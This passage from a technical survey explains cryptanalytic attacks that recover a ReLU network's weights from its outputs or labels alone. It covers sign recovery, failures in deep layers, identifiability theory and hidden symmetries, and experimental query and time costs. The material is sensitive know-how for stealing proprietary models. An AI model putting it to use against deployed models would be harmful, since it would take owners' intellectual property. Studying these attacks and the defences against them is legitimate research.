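Canales-Martínez and colleagues combined the methods on the 256-neuron CIFAR-10 network described above, which has about 1.25 million parameters. They used SOE for the first two hidden layers, the wiggle for the next five and the special method for the last. SOE took 16 seconds per layer, and the special method took about three minutes. The wiggle took about four minutes per neuron, using 200 critical points for each. The signs within a layer can be found independently, so a computer with 256 cores could find all the network's signs in about half an hour.

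Canales-Martínez and colleagues also ran the wiggle on all eight layers for comparison, and it got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, all among the least certain votes. For one neuron in the seventh layer, the vote was 105 to 95 for the wrong sign. They expected that testing more critical points would correct such errors. In a network that widens from 100 inputs to three hidden layers of 200 neurons, the wiggle found every sign in the first two hidden layers.

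Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested sign recovery alone. They assumed that the attacker already had every neuron's signature and had extracted all the earlier layers correctly, and they did not run the 2020 signature recovery on the network. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker who had this information could also recover the signs.

### Hard neurons, and where the time goes

Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 signature recovery and the wiggle in one program, and found that using additional critical points often does not improve sign recovery. The vote for a neuron usually settles after about 10 wiggles, and in many networks the number of correct signs had stopped rising by the 25th wiggle. Neurons with correct signs typically had more than 75% of their votes on one side, while those with wrong signs averaged 64%.

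The hard cases tend to be neurons whose weights are close to those of others in the same layer, because any step that changes one neuron's value also changes its neighbours' values. Foerster and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the weights of two hard neurons. When they moved a neuron's weights away from its neighbours', the wiggle found the right sign with high confidence. When they moved them closer, the wiggle returned the wrong sign, also with high confidence, so a lopsided vote can be wrong.

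Foerster and colleagues proposed using only 15 critical points per neuron and leaving a sign open if the vote is closer than 60 to 40. The attacker then extracts the next layer once for every combination of the open signs. A wrong combination gives signatures that predict critical points where there are none, which roughly 100 queries are enough to detect. With x open signs this takes 2^x extractions, so the search is again exponential, but only in the number of open signs. They considered up to ten open signs manageable. In 13 of their test networks, the wiggle got at most four signs wrong, but in four of the 13, one of the wrong signs had at least 60% of the vote and so would not have been left open. They did not implement the parallel search.

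Foerster and colleagues also timed the extraction and showed that finding signs was no longer the slow part. On the second layer of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, finding the signs took about seven seconds, while finding the signatures took about eight minutes for one trained network and 78 minutes for another that differed only in its random seed. Networks trained on random data, which earlier studies had used for testing, were much faster to extract. Foerster and colleagues attribute the slower extraction of the digit classifiers to rarely active neurons, whose critical points are hard to find.

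Depth mattered even more. In a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, Foerster and colleagues spent over 36 hours on the fourth layer and recovered 6 of its 16 neurons. They recovered none in the eighth layer. As in the 2024 sign tests, they attacked each layer separately and assumed the earlier layers were correct.

### Why signatures fail in deeper layers

Liu and colleagues traced these failures to two faults in the 2020 method. One is that a critical point in a deep layer often provides too few independent equations. Suppose two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second, and input steps change the three second-layer values by u, v and u + v. A third-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 3) then changes by

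u + 2v + 3(u + v) = 4u + 5v

A neuron with any weights of the form (4 − t, 5 − t, t), such as (4, 5, 0), would do the same. The 2020 method would return one of these solutions, usually a wrong one. The problem gets worse with depth because a single earlier layer with few active neurons is enough to cause it. In the fourth layer of a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution.

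Liu and colleagues keep all the solutions from one critical point and intersect them with those from another. At a point where different first-layer neurons are active, the three second-layer changes might be u, v and u − v. The same neuron then changes by 4u − v, which fits any weights of the form (4 − s, s − 1, s). Only (1, 2, 3) fits both forms. This example has three equations and three unknowns (t, s and the relative scale of the two measurements), so even two points from unrelated neurons would usually have a common solution. So Liu and colleagues combine two points only if comparing them gives more equations than unknowns. With this change, they could use at least 90% of the critical points in the layer they were attacking.

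The other fault is that partial signatures of a neuron in a deeper layer can match, although Carlini and colleagues had expected them not to. Suppose that, while extracting layer 4, the attacker finds two critical points of a layer-6 neuron, and that the same neurons in layers 4 and 5 are active at both. Those two layers then act as the same matrix at both points, so the partial signatures match and the attacker mistakes them for the signature of a layer-4 neuron.

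To filter out points that belong to deeper layers, Liu and colleagues use the fact that a critical surface bends where it meets neurons from earlier layers. They calculate 100 places where the flat continuation of a newly found hyperplane should meet the part of the network already extracted, and query the oracle there. If the surface is missing from any of them, it must have bent at a neuron that the attacker hasn't extracted yet, so the point belongs to a deeper layer. A surface that passes this test may still come from a deeper layer, so they also screen the clusters of matching signatures afterwards.

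### From separate layers to a complete attack

When Liu and colleagues first published these repairs in 2025, they tested each layer separately, giving the attack a perfect copy of the earlier layers. They recovered more than 90% of the weights in every layer of three networks with eight hidden layers. When they used their own recovered layers instead of perfect copies, rounding errors stopped two of the extractions at the third layer and produced wrong signatures in the other by the fifth.

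The 2026 version, presented at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt, adds ways to limit these errors, such as bringing a recovered layer's neurons to a similar scale before using them. Because each signature has an arbitrary scale, the scale factors in one layer ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, which distorted the next layer's weights. In one neuron, a weight ratio that should have been 0.92 came out as 0.95 without rescaling and 0.92 with it.

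Liu and colleagues combine the wiggle with SOE to find the signs without an exponential search over the hard neurons. They collect equations from several inputs that have the same active neurons in later layers but different ones in earlier layers. These inputs share the same unknowns, and each can add independent equations. If there are still too few equations, the attacker also uses neurons identified as inactive with high confidence using the wiggle, since their coefficients must be zero. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the first end-to-end extraction method that runs in polynomial time.

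The copies are judged by coverage, the share of inputs on which no missing weight or neuron affects the output. The table compares tests in which the earlier layers were assumed correct with end-to-end attacks.

| Network | Coverage, earlier layers assumed correct | End to end, 2025 | End to end, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight layers of 8 neurons | 92% | stopped at layer 3 | all eight layers, 73% coverage |
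| Digits, eight layers of 8 neurons | 74% | wrong signatures by layer 5 | all eight layers, 75% coverage |
| Digits, eight layers of 16 neurons | 71% | stopped at layer 3 | stopped at layer 7 |

The CIFAR-10 attack took about 930 million queries and 20 hours, while the attack on the smaller digit classifier took about 300 million queries and under two hours. On the covered inputs, the copies' outputs were accurate to within about 0.04% and 0.003%, respectively. In the 16-neuron network, the attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, too imprecisely to determine their signs.

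Coverage is more informative than the number of weights recovered. The end-to-end attack on the CIFAR-10 network recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect its output, but left over a quarter of the inputs uncovered. Almost all of the network's weights are in its first layer, which is easy to extract, and a few missing weights in later layers affect many inputs. A single weight in the fourth layer caused most of the drop in coverage from 92% to 73%. Because coverage was measured on random points with coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, it doesn't show how often the copy would be right on photographs.

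More queries can recover some of the missing weights. In the layer-by-layer test, doubling the number of critical points raised coverage of the 16-neuron digit classifier from 71% to 80%. Coverage of the 8-neuron classifier rose by less than a percentage point, because the attack can't measure some of its missing weights. The attack can measure the weight between two neurons only at a critical point of the later neuron where the earlier one is active. Some pairs have no such point, even though both neurons are active together elsewhere and the weight affects the output.

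Liu and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier with sixteen layers of eight neurons. Even when given the earlier layers, they recovered nothing from the last four, where the critical points almost never supplied enough equations to combine. On a network with sixteen layers of 256 neurons, they collected 100,000 critical points to attack the fourth layer. Only about 12% of the points belonged to that layer, and they reached the computer's limits before finding enough matching signatures.

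## When do a network's answers determine its parameters?

Some of the weights that Liu and colleagues' attack missed affect the output, and a better attack might find them. Others make no difference to any answer. To see which weights no attack could recover, suppose an attacker could query every possible input and so knew the network's function exactly. Mathematicians call the parameters identifiable if every network with the same architecture and function has the same parameters, apart from reordered and rescaled neurons.

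### The symmetries that every ReLU network has

A hidden layer and the layer after it together compute

A(i+1) σ(A(i) z + b(i)) + b(i+1)

Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Since σ acts on each coordinate separately, σ(Pv) = Pσ(v). Let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which rescales the neurons. Since ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t) for c > 0, σ(Dv) = Dσ(v). With M = DP,

A(i+1) M⁻¹ σ(M A(i) z + M b(i)) = A(i+1) M⁻¹ M σ(A(i) z + b(i)) = A(i+1) σ(A(i) z + b(i))

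The owner could therefore store M A(i), M b(i) and A(i+1) M⁻¹ instead without changing any answer. Rescaling leaves one free number per hidden neuron. A 784-128-1 network has 100,609 parameters and 128 hidden neurons, so its function can fix at most 100,481 independent numbers. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two includes networks that reach the corresponding maximum.

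Sigmoid-type networks have different symmetries. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but the neuron can't be rescaled. In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, Fefferman (1994) proved that a tanh network's function determines its architecture and parameters up to reordering and sign changes, under conditions that exclude special cases such as zero weights. Carlini and colleagues note in their paper on label-only extraction that the proof gives no effective procedure for finding the parameters.

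### Neurons that leave no trace

ReLU networks can have further ambiguities, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick call hidden symmetries. The simplest involves a neuron that never switches. On an unrestricted input space, every first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight switches somewhere, but a deeper neuron may not. Suppose its inputs h1 and h2 are outputs of earlier ReLUs, and so never negative. Then ReLU(h1 + 2 h2 + 1) is always active, and the attacker can't determine its bias, because a change in the next layer's bias can cancel any small change to it. With two such neurons, the weights are ambiguous too:

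ReLU(h1 + 2 h2 + 1) + ReLU(3 h1 + h2 + 1) = ReLU(2 h1 + h2 + 1) + ReLU(2 h1 + 2 h2 + 1)

Both sides equal 4 h1 + 3 h2 + 2, and here a single neuron could replace the pair. Grillo and Montúfar proved that ambiguity can also occur without such redundancy in networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each such architecture has an open set of parameters for which no narrower network of the same depth computes the same function, yet some weights can vary continuously without changing that function. Because the set is open, sufficiently small changes to the weights do not remove the ambiguity.

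Two neurons can also cancel each other's kinks:

ReLU(x1 + x3) − ReLU(−x1 − x3) = x1 + x3

Both neurons in ReLU(x1 + x3) − ReLU(−x1 − x3) have the critical hyperplane x1 + x3 = 0, but the expression equals x1 + x3, which has no kink there. Moving the hyperplane to x1 + x3 = 7 and adding an output bias of 7 gives the same function, since ReLU(x1 + x3 − 7) − ReLU(−x1 − x3 + 7) + 7 also equals x1 + x3.

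Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses the same identity to build two networks whose kinks are all visible but whose signs are ambiguous:

- ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

All three neurons have opposite signs in the two networks. Reversing a neuron changes the output by the value entering it, and the three values add up to −4 at every input, so changing the final constant can cancel the difference. No sign test could tell these networks apart. A researcher who compared an extracted copy with the victim neuron by neuron might count three sign errors even though the copy gives the same output as the victim at every input.

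This coincidence is fragile because it requires the three weight vectors to add up to exactly zero. Ramakrishnan proved that, among networks with one hidden layer, those with only the standard symmetries are dense, so an arbitrarily small change to the weights can remove any further ambiguity.

In a deeper network, a later layer can block a neuron's effect. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), the inner neuron switches at x = 0, but the outer neuron is inactive there and the output stays at zero. The output's only kink is at x = 1. For any t > −1, the network ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t) computes the same function, so the inner bias could be any number above −1.

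*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a condition under which a network's function determines a first-layer neuron's critical hyperplane. The result covers networks with two hidden layers, more than one input and more than one first-layer neuron, provided they are generic, meaning that their weights avoid a thin set of exact coincidences. If at least one second-layer neuron is active somewhere on the hyperplane, every generic network with the same architecture and function must also have that hyperplane. The function can therefore leave a first-layer hyperplane undetermined only if the whole second layer is inactive everywhere on it.

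Gegenfurtner and colleagues also built networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not. Checking an extracted network layer by layer therefore can't prove that its parameters are unique. For a class of networks with two hidden layers, which they call bottleneck networks, they give a polynomial-time test of whether two generic sets of parameters compute the same function.

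Single weights can also be impossible to determine. If two neurons in adjacent layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect, because for every input either the earlier neuron outputs zero or the later one does.

A neuron's weights can also be ambiguous when its inputs depend on one another. In the earlier example, the attacker needed a second critical point to find the weights (1, 2, 3). If the neuron's third input were always the sum of the other two, any weights of the form (4 − t, 5 − t, t) would fit at every point.

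Even the number of layers can be ambiguous. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Both return x when x is between 0 and 1, and are constant on each side of that range. Zhang and Bölcskei characterise all such pairs of networks on inputs between 0 and 1 by translating each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Two non-degenerate networks compute the same function on these inputs if and only if one formula can be turned into the other by applying the logic's axioms finitely many times.

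### Which networks are identifiable?

Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction method relies on two conditions. First, neighbouring regions with different sets of active neurons must have different affine functions, so that every bend is visible. Second, the critical surfaces of every pair of neurons in adjacent layers must cross. When both conditions hold, the method can recover the layers and the weights between them from the bends.

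Grillo and Montúfar point out that this argument excludes a second set of parameters only if that set also meets the conditions, and that it does not determine the signs in the last hidden layer. Ramakrishnan's two networks meet both conditions and still compute the same function.

Other theorems establish that identifiable parameters exist for whole families of architectures. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves one such theorem, and *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) extends the approach to networks that widen. The table, which follows Grillo and Montúfar's analysis, shows which alternative parameters each argument excludes.

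| Theorem | Layer widths | Alternatives excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert | at least two, never increasing | generic parameters |
| Grigsby and colleagues | hidden layers at least as wide as the input | parameters that meet the two geometric conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | input and hidden layers at least two | all parameters |

Grillo and Montúfar also found a gap in the 2023 construction, which relies on crossings being visible in the network's output. A later layer may be inactive near those crossings, which would hide them. Their own construction keeps at least one neuron in each layer active throughout the relevant part of the input space.

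All three theorems show that a set of identifiable parameters exists, but not that a typical network's parameters belong to it. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) addresses the case where the attacker can query only part of the input space. It shows that if two networks with the same layer widths meet certain geometric conditions and give the same outputs on a given domain, their parameters are the same up to reordering and positive rescaling.

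### How common are hidden symmetries?

To estimate this, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures. For each network, they computed how the output at many random inputs responds to a small change in each parameter, and counted the independent responses. If the count reaches its maximum, which is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, no continuous hidden symmetry exists near those parameters.

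With three hidden layers, 25% of networks reached the maximum when the input and all hidden layers had width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that later layers have more chances to block earlier ones in deeper networks, and that critical surfaces are more likely to cross in higher dimensions. When the input was fixed at five dimensions, widening the hidden layers slightly reduced the share.

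The sampled inputs may have missed small regions where further parameters matter, so the true shares could be higher. On the other hand, the count can't detect a separate set of parameters far away, such as one with several signs reversed. The networks were also untrained, but the results still suggest that a perfect attack on a deep, narrow network would often leave some weights undetermined.

### Identifiable does not mean easy to extract

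An attacker with unlimited queries can keep querying until a rare event occurs, such as a nonzero output from one of the almost-always-zero networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed. An efficient attack makes too few queries to rely on this, so a guarantee of efficient extraction must restrict the networks or accept some error.

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for every ReLU network with one hidden layer, including those with redundant neurons. It runs in polynomial time, makes a polynomial number of queries, and returns a network whose average squared error is small on normally distributed inputs. The copy's parameters need not match the victim's. A copy of g could miss H3 entirely and still satisfy the guarantee, because normally distributed inputs almost never reach x3 = −10.

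*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2023) restricts the networks instead. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for networks whose weights avoid certain exact coincidences, one for networks with a single hidden layer and one for a large class of networks with two (the third layer in the title is the output). This class includes most networks whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer. When the first hidden layer is narrower than the input, an attacker can usually control the value entering each of its neurons independently, which the preimage test for signs also requires. Neither paper's guarantee covers the eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues attacked, where the evidence for efficient extraction comes from experiments.

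### What labels leave undetermined

An attacker who sees only labels loses more information. Suppose the last hidden layer outputs the vector h(x) and the logits are A h(x) + b. Biswas and colleagues note that the owner could replace the output layer by

A′ = λA + 1vᵀ, b′ = λb + β1

where λ is any positive number, v any vector, β any number and 1 a column of ones. The logit of class k changes from f_k(x) to

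λ f_k(x) + v·h(x) + β

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same quantity to each, does not change which logit is largest, so every label stays the same. With d neurons in the last hidden layer, this leaves d + 2 of the output layer's parameters undetermined. The largest network in Carlini and colleagues' label-only experiments has 64 neurons in its last hidden layer and ten classes, so 66 of its output layer's 650 parameters are undetermined.

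The lost scale matters to anyone who wants to recover the victim's confidence as well as its decisions. At (0, 1, 0), g is 2, which gives class A a score of 0.88. The function 5g produces the same labels everywhere, but its score for A there is 0.99995. An attacker would need the full scores to tell the two functions apart.

An attacker who sees only labels can also miss entire neurons. If the score for A minus the score for B is ReLU(x1) + 1, every input gets the label A, and the attacker learns nothing about the neuron. More generally, Carlini and colleagues note that label-only extraction can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary, although they consider such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks.

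## How can labels alone reveal the weights?

An attacker who sees raw outputs can find both kinks of g on the line of inputs (t, 0, 1). An attacker who sees only labels gets A everywhere on the line except at t = 1, where g touches zero, and a search would almost never hit that exact point. The kink at t = 0 doesn't change the label because g is positive on both sides.

The decision boundary reveals more, because it bends where it meets a critical hyperplane. The tilt of each flat piece depends on the slopes of g in that region. An attacker can use labels alone to find boundary points to almost any precision, then use those points to measure the tilts and find where two pieces meet.

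### Measuring the tilt

The search starts from two inputs with different labels, such as (0, ¼, 2), which is in class A, and (0, ¼, −1), which is in class B. Repeatedly halving the interval between them leads to the boundary point (0, ¼, 0). About 40 halvings shrink an interval of length 1 to 10^−12.

The tilt of a flat piece is given by its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. To measure the normal m, the attacker steps off the boundary by a small amount α along one axis, then searches along another axis for the step β that leads back. The two steps must cancel, so

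α m1 + β m2 = 0, which gives m2 / m1 = −α / β

At the boundary point (0, 0.6, −0.4), for instance, after a step of 0.1 along the first axis, a step of −0.05 along the second axis or −0.2 along the third returns to the boundary. The normal is therefore a multiple of (1, 2, ½), or equivalently of (2, 4, 1). At (0, ¼, 0), small steps along the first two axes stay on the boundary, so the normal is a multiple of (0, 0, 1).

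Each component of a normal needs its own search. With 784 inputs and 40 queries per search, measuring the normals on both sides of a bend takes about 63,000 queries, some 40 times as many as Abad and colleagues' numeric method needs at a kink.

### The first label-only attack

In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues used these normals in the first attack to recover ReLU networks from labels alone. They look for boundary points where every neuron in the layer before the target layer is active, but only one neuron in the target layer is. The normal at such a point depends on that one neuron. At (0, 3, −11), for example, only neuron 1 of g is active, and the normal is (2, 4, 0), a multiple of the neuron's signature.

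The attacker can't tell from labels which neurons are active, and so has to guess. The attacker collects many boundary points, then picks one for each of the n neurons and one more for the output layer. The attacker solves for the weights as if each point had the required pattern of active neurons, and checks the resulting network against the oracle. There can be almost 2^n patterns, so there are about 2^(n(n+1)) ways to pick the points. The attacker also guesses one sign for each of the k hidden layers. The computing time grows as n · 2^(n² + n + k), and the number of queries grows as 2^n.

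In their paper on label-only extraction, Carlini and colleagues say the 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues uses a polynomial number of queries but takes exponential time because it searches through all combinations of neuron signs. Chen and colleagues, in their own analysis, instead attribute most of the running time to picking the points.

On either account, the attack is limited to networks with very few hidden neurons. Chen and colleagues tested at most four. Their networks with two hidden layers had two neurons in each layer and random, untrained weights. They also extracted ten trained classifiers with two hidden neurons that each separated two classes, such as the digits 0 and 1 or birds and cats. This took about 1.3 million queries for digits and 5 million for photographs. Large inputs were less of a problem. One of the networks they tested had 25,120 inputs, four hidden neurons and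 about 100,000 parameters. Every attack finished within several hours on one processor core.

The attack works only on networks with a single output, and it fails if a required pattern never occurs on the boundary. It could not extract g, for example, because g is below −10 wherever only neuron 2 is active, so the boundary never passes through that region.

### Following the boundary to a bend

Carlini and colleagues posted their label-only attack in October 2024 and presented it at Eurocrypt in 2025. The attack searches for dual points, where the decision boundary bends, so it doesn't have to guess activation patterns.

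From (0, ¼, 0), the attacker takes a small step in a random direction and searches for the boundary again, finding it at, say, (0, 0.3, 0). The line through the two points runs along the boundary, so the attacker can follow it in longer steps. Up to (0, ½, 0), queries just above and just below the line return different labels. At (0, 0.6, 0), both queries return A because the boundary has bent away from the line. Another search finds the boundary at (0, 0.6, −0.4), where the normal is (2, 4, 1). The plane through this point with that normal meets the original line at (0, ½, 0), which is the dual point.

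The dual space lies in both flat pieces of the boundary, so it is perpendicular to both normals. For g this leaves a single direction, (2, −1, 0). The line through (0, ½, 0) in that direction also lies in H1, the critical hyperplane of neuron 1. In a network with 3,072 inputs, the dual space has 3,070 dimensions and the critical hyperplane has 3,071. One dual point therefore reveals all but one dimension of the hyperplane, leaving its angle of rotation around the dual space unknown.

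With numeric outputs, one dual point would be enough, because subtracting the gradients on its two sides gives (2, 4, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (2, 4, 0). Labels give the directions of the normals but not their lengths. An attacker who recorded them as (1, 2, ½) and (0, 0, 1) would get the difference (1, 2, −½), which is not a multiple of the signature. To fix the last dimension, the attacker needs another dual point of the same neuron:

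| Dual point | Normal where neuron 1 is inactive | Normal where neuron 1 is active | Dual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ½, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 4, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 5, 1) | (2, −1, 3) |

The only direction perpendicular to both dual directions is (1, 2, 0), which is the signature of neuron 1. The neuron's value must be zero at both dual points, so its bias is −1.

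### Which dual points belong together?

A random walk along the boundary can end at any neuron's critical hyperplane, so the attacker has to sort the dual points by neuron. To compare two dual points, the attacker collects the directions of both dual spaces and the vector between the points. If the points belong to the same first-layer neuron, these vectors all lie in its critical hyperplane, so their rank (the number of independent directions among them) is lower than the input dimension. Otherwise they normally span the whole input space.

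The vectors for the two dual points in the table are (2, −1, 0), (2, −1, 3) and (1, −½, 1), which have rank 2, so the points pass the test. The point (0, 3, −10) is a dual point of neuron 3, with dual direction (2, −1, 0). Comparing it with (1, 0, 1) gives the vectors (2, −1, 0), (2, −1, 3) and (1, −3, 11), which have rank 3, so these points belong to different neurons.

Rounding errors make the rank hard to determine directly, so Carlini and colleagues compute the smallest singular value of the collected vectors, which is close to zero if the vectors nearly lie in one hyperplane. This value separated matching from non-matching pairs almost perfectly. They removed the few remaining false matches by also requiring groups of three points to be consistent.

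The test can also fail without any rounding error. The origin is a dual point of neuron 2, with dual direction (1, 1, 0). The point (1, 0, 1) is a dual point of a different neuron, with dual direction (2, −1, 3). These two directions and the difference between the points, (1, 0, 1), have rank 2 because both points lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary. The direction perpendicular to all three vectors is that piece's normal, (−1, 1, 1). *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) lists this as a source of false signatures that doesn't arise in attacks on numeric outputs, and screens for it by comparing each candidate signature with the normals already measured.

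### Reaching the deeper layers

For a later layer, the attacker discards any dual point at which an already extracted neuron has the value zero, since that neuron causes the bend. Around each remaining point, the extracted layers act as a fixed matrix. Multiplying the dual directions by this matrix maps them to the input of the target layer, where the attacker can repeat the rank test.

In the layer before the target layer, inactive neurons output zero, which lowers the highest rank that the vectors can reach. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare the rank with the number of neurons in that earlier layer that are active at one or both dual points. Suppose the earlier layer has 256 neurons, and each is independently active at half of the dual points. About 192 of them will then be active at one or both points in a pair. The vectors would normally have rank 192 if the two points belong to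 different target neurons, and at most 191 if they belong to the same one. The pair gives no information about the weights from the other 64 neurons.

The attacker therefore combines more than two dual points per neuron, until every neuron in the previous layer has been active at least once. Under the same assumption, eight points would miss an average of one weight out of 256, and 15 would usually miss none. In trained networks, some neurons are active much less often than others. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, a few thousand dual points were enough for the first layer, but later layers could require millions because some neurons were almost never active.

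### The distance vote

As with numeric outputs, the sign needs a separate test. The neuron wiggle compares how fast the output changes on the two sides of a critical hyperplane, and labels don't reveal those rates. Carlini and colleagues measure distances instead. From a dual point, the attacker moves away from the critical hyperplane on each side, following the decision boundary, and records the distance to the first bend caused by a neuron in a later layer.

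As in the wiggle, the target neuron contributes only on its active side, so values in later layers tend to change faster there, and one of them usually reaches zero sooner. For example, suppose a later neuron's value starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.12 per unit of distance on the active side and by 0.1 on the inactive side. The later neuron switches after 5 units on the active side and 6 on the inactive side. The vote goes to the side with the shorter distance, which here is the active side.

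The expected difference follows from the estimate for the wiggle, in which the target neuron changes about as much as all the other neurons in its layer combined. If both changes have length 1, the layer's total change has length √(1² + 1²) = √2 on the active side and 1 on the inactive side. The predicted ratio of speeds is therefore about 1.4 for any layer width. The average ratio in the experiments was about 1.2. The gap could arise because the attacker doesn't fully control the layer's inputs. If the attacker can move them in only half of the possible directions, the same estimate gives √1.5, or about 1.22.

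Neurons in the target layer or earlier layers can also bend the boundary during the walk. The attacker can recognise these bends because they already know those neurons' weights, at least up to sign. They then either discard the dual point or measure the new normal and continue walking. When the target is the last hidden layer, there are no later neurons to bend the boundary, so the walk continues until the boundary meets that of another class.

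A single vote can easily be wrong. In the second hidden layer of the network that Carlini and colleagues tested, later neurons moved faster on the active side 96% of the time for an average target neuron, but only 64% of the time for the hardest one. In the third layer, the figures were 82% and 59%. The attacker therefore repeats the test at many dual points. If a share p of N votes favours one side, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability α that a fair coin would produce such a lead:

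α ≤ exp(−2 (p − ½)² N)

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, and the attacker needs about 10 votes if they all agree, 100 if 65% agree, and 1,000 if 55% agree. The formula limits the risk of error from chance, but it doesn't account for neurons for which the walk tends to be shorter on the wrong side.

Ito and colleagues tested the vote with 50 dual points per neuron on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The vote gave the right sign for 105 of 128 neurons in the second layer, 85 in the third and 80 in the fourth. In the fifth layer it was right for 67 of 126, hardly better than guessing. None of the votes reached high confidence, as expected with so few points.

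The vote can't be used on g, which has no second hidden layer and no third class. The normals determine the signs instead, by the same reasoning as in the SOE method. When the normals are written as combinations of the three signatures, neuron 1's signature, (1, 2, 0), has coefficient 0 in (0, 0, 1) and coefficient 2 in (2, 4, 1). Neuron 1 must therefore be inactive where the normal is (0, 0, 1). The formula x1 + 2 x2 − 1 is negative there, so its sign is correct.

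Boundary points also give the output layer. With unknown output weights w1, w2 and w3 and constant c, the condition that the output is zero becomes:

| Boundary point | Hidden values | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, ½, 0) | 0, 0, 10 | 10 w3 + c = 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0, 1, 11 | w2 + 11 w3 + c = 0 |
| (0, 0.6, −0.4) | 0.2, 0, 9.6 | 0.2 w1 + 9.6 w3 + c = 0 |

The solution is w1 = 2 w3, w2 = −w3 and c = −10 w3. The label A at (0, 1, 0) shows that w3 is positive. The attacker now knows g except for a positive scale factor, which labels can't reveal.

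### The CIFAR-10 test

Carlini and colleagues tested their methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers (256, 256, 256 and 64), and 935,370 parameters. It classifies 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for a fully connected network on this task. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core computer with graphics processors, and most weights were accurate to at least 18 bits.

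They estimate that finding the signs would take about 8.5 hours on the same computer, working on 64 neurons at a time. Every sign was correct:

| Hidden layer | Neurons | Average dual points per neuron | Lowest confidence | Average time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 100 | 100% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 256 | 1,142 | 86% | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 256 | 1,275 | 88% | 58 minutes |
| 4 | 64 | 876 | 98% | 39 minutes |

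In the first layer, the attacker can change one neuron's value without changing the others. Later layers then don't change on the neuron's inactive side, and every vote is correct. In the second and third layers, 13 neurons had a confidence below 75% after the first run, so Carlini and colleagues tested them again with new dual points.

The experiment used more than labels. Carlini and colleagues assumed a perfect copy of all earlier layers whenever they attacked a new one. They computed the normals from the network's weights instead of searching for them through queries. For the sign tests, they supplied the dual points and normals in advance. Ito and colleagues add that the tests used the network's internal states to detect when a neuron switched. With labels alone, small errors in a normal can look like bends. Longer steps use fewer queries but can skip a real bend.

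The 16 hours also exclude the time needed to sort the dual points by neuron. With a million dual points, comparing every pair would take about 10^12 rank tests, which Carlini and colleagues expected to take weeks without further optimisation. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed a sample of rank tests on a network of the same size. Each test took about 2.3 seconds for the first layer, where sorting 100,000 dual points would require 1.3 billion tests. Run one after another, these would take about 94 years, although Chen, Tang and colleagues also propose much faster tests. Ito and colleagues have questioned whether the attack stays polynomial in deep networks.

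Ito and colleagues report that an updated version of the Eurocrypt paper includes a full extraction from labels alone. The target has 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. It is untrained, and its design makes the signs easier to find. The weight vectors within each hidden layer are perpendicular, and the biases keep each neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs. The attack looks for dual points where every neuron in the earlier layers is active. From such a point, a walk on the inactive side leaves the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches. If a later neuron bends the boundary first, the walk must therefore be on the active side.

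## Does label-only extraction stay feasible in deep networks?

Carlini and colleagues claim that the queries and computing time of their label-only attack grow only polynomially with the number of neurons. They estimate that the number of dual points needed per neuron grows with the logarithm of the layer's width, if neurons in the previous layer are active about half the time. Ito and colleagues point out that the claim holds only if dual points for every neuron can be found with polynomially many queries. Their Crypto 2026 paper gives evidence that some neurons in deep networks switch between active and inactive far too rarely for this to be possible.

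### Neurons that almost never switch

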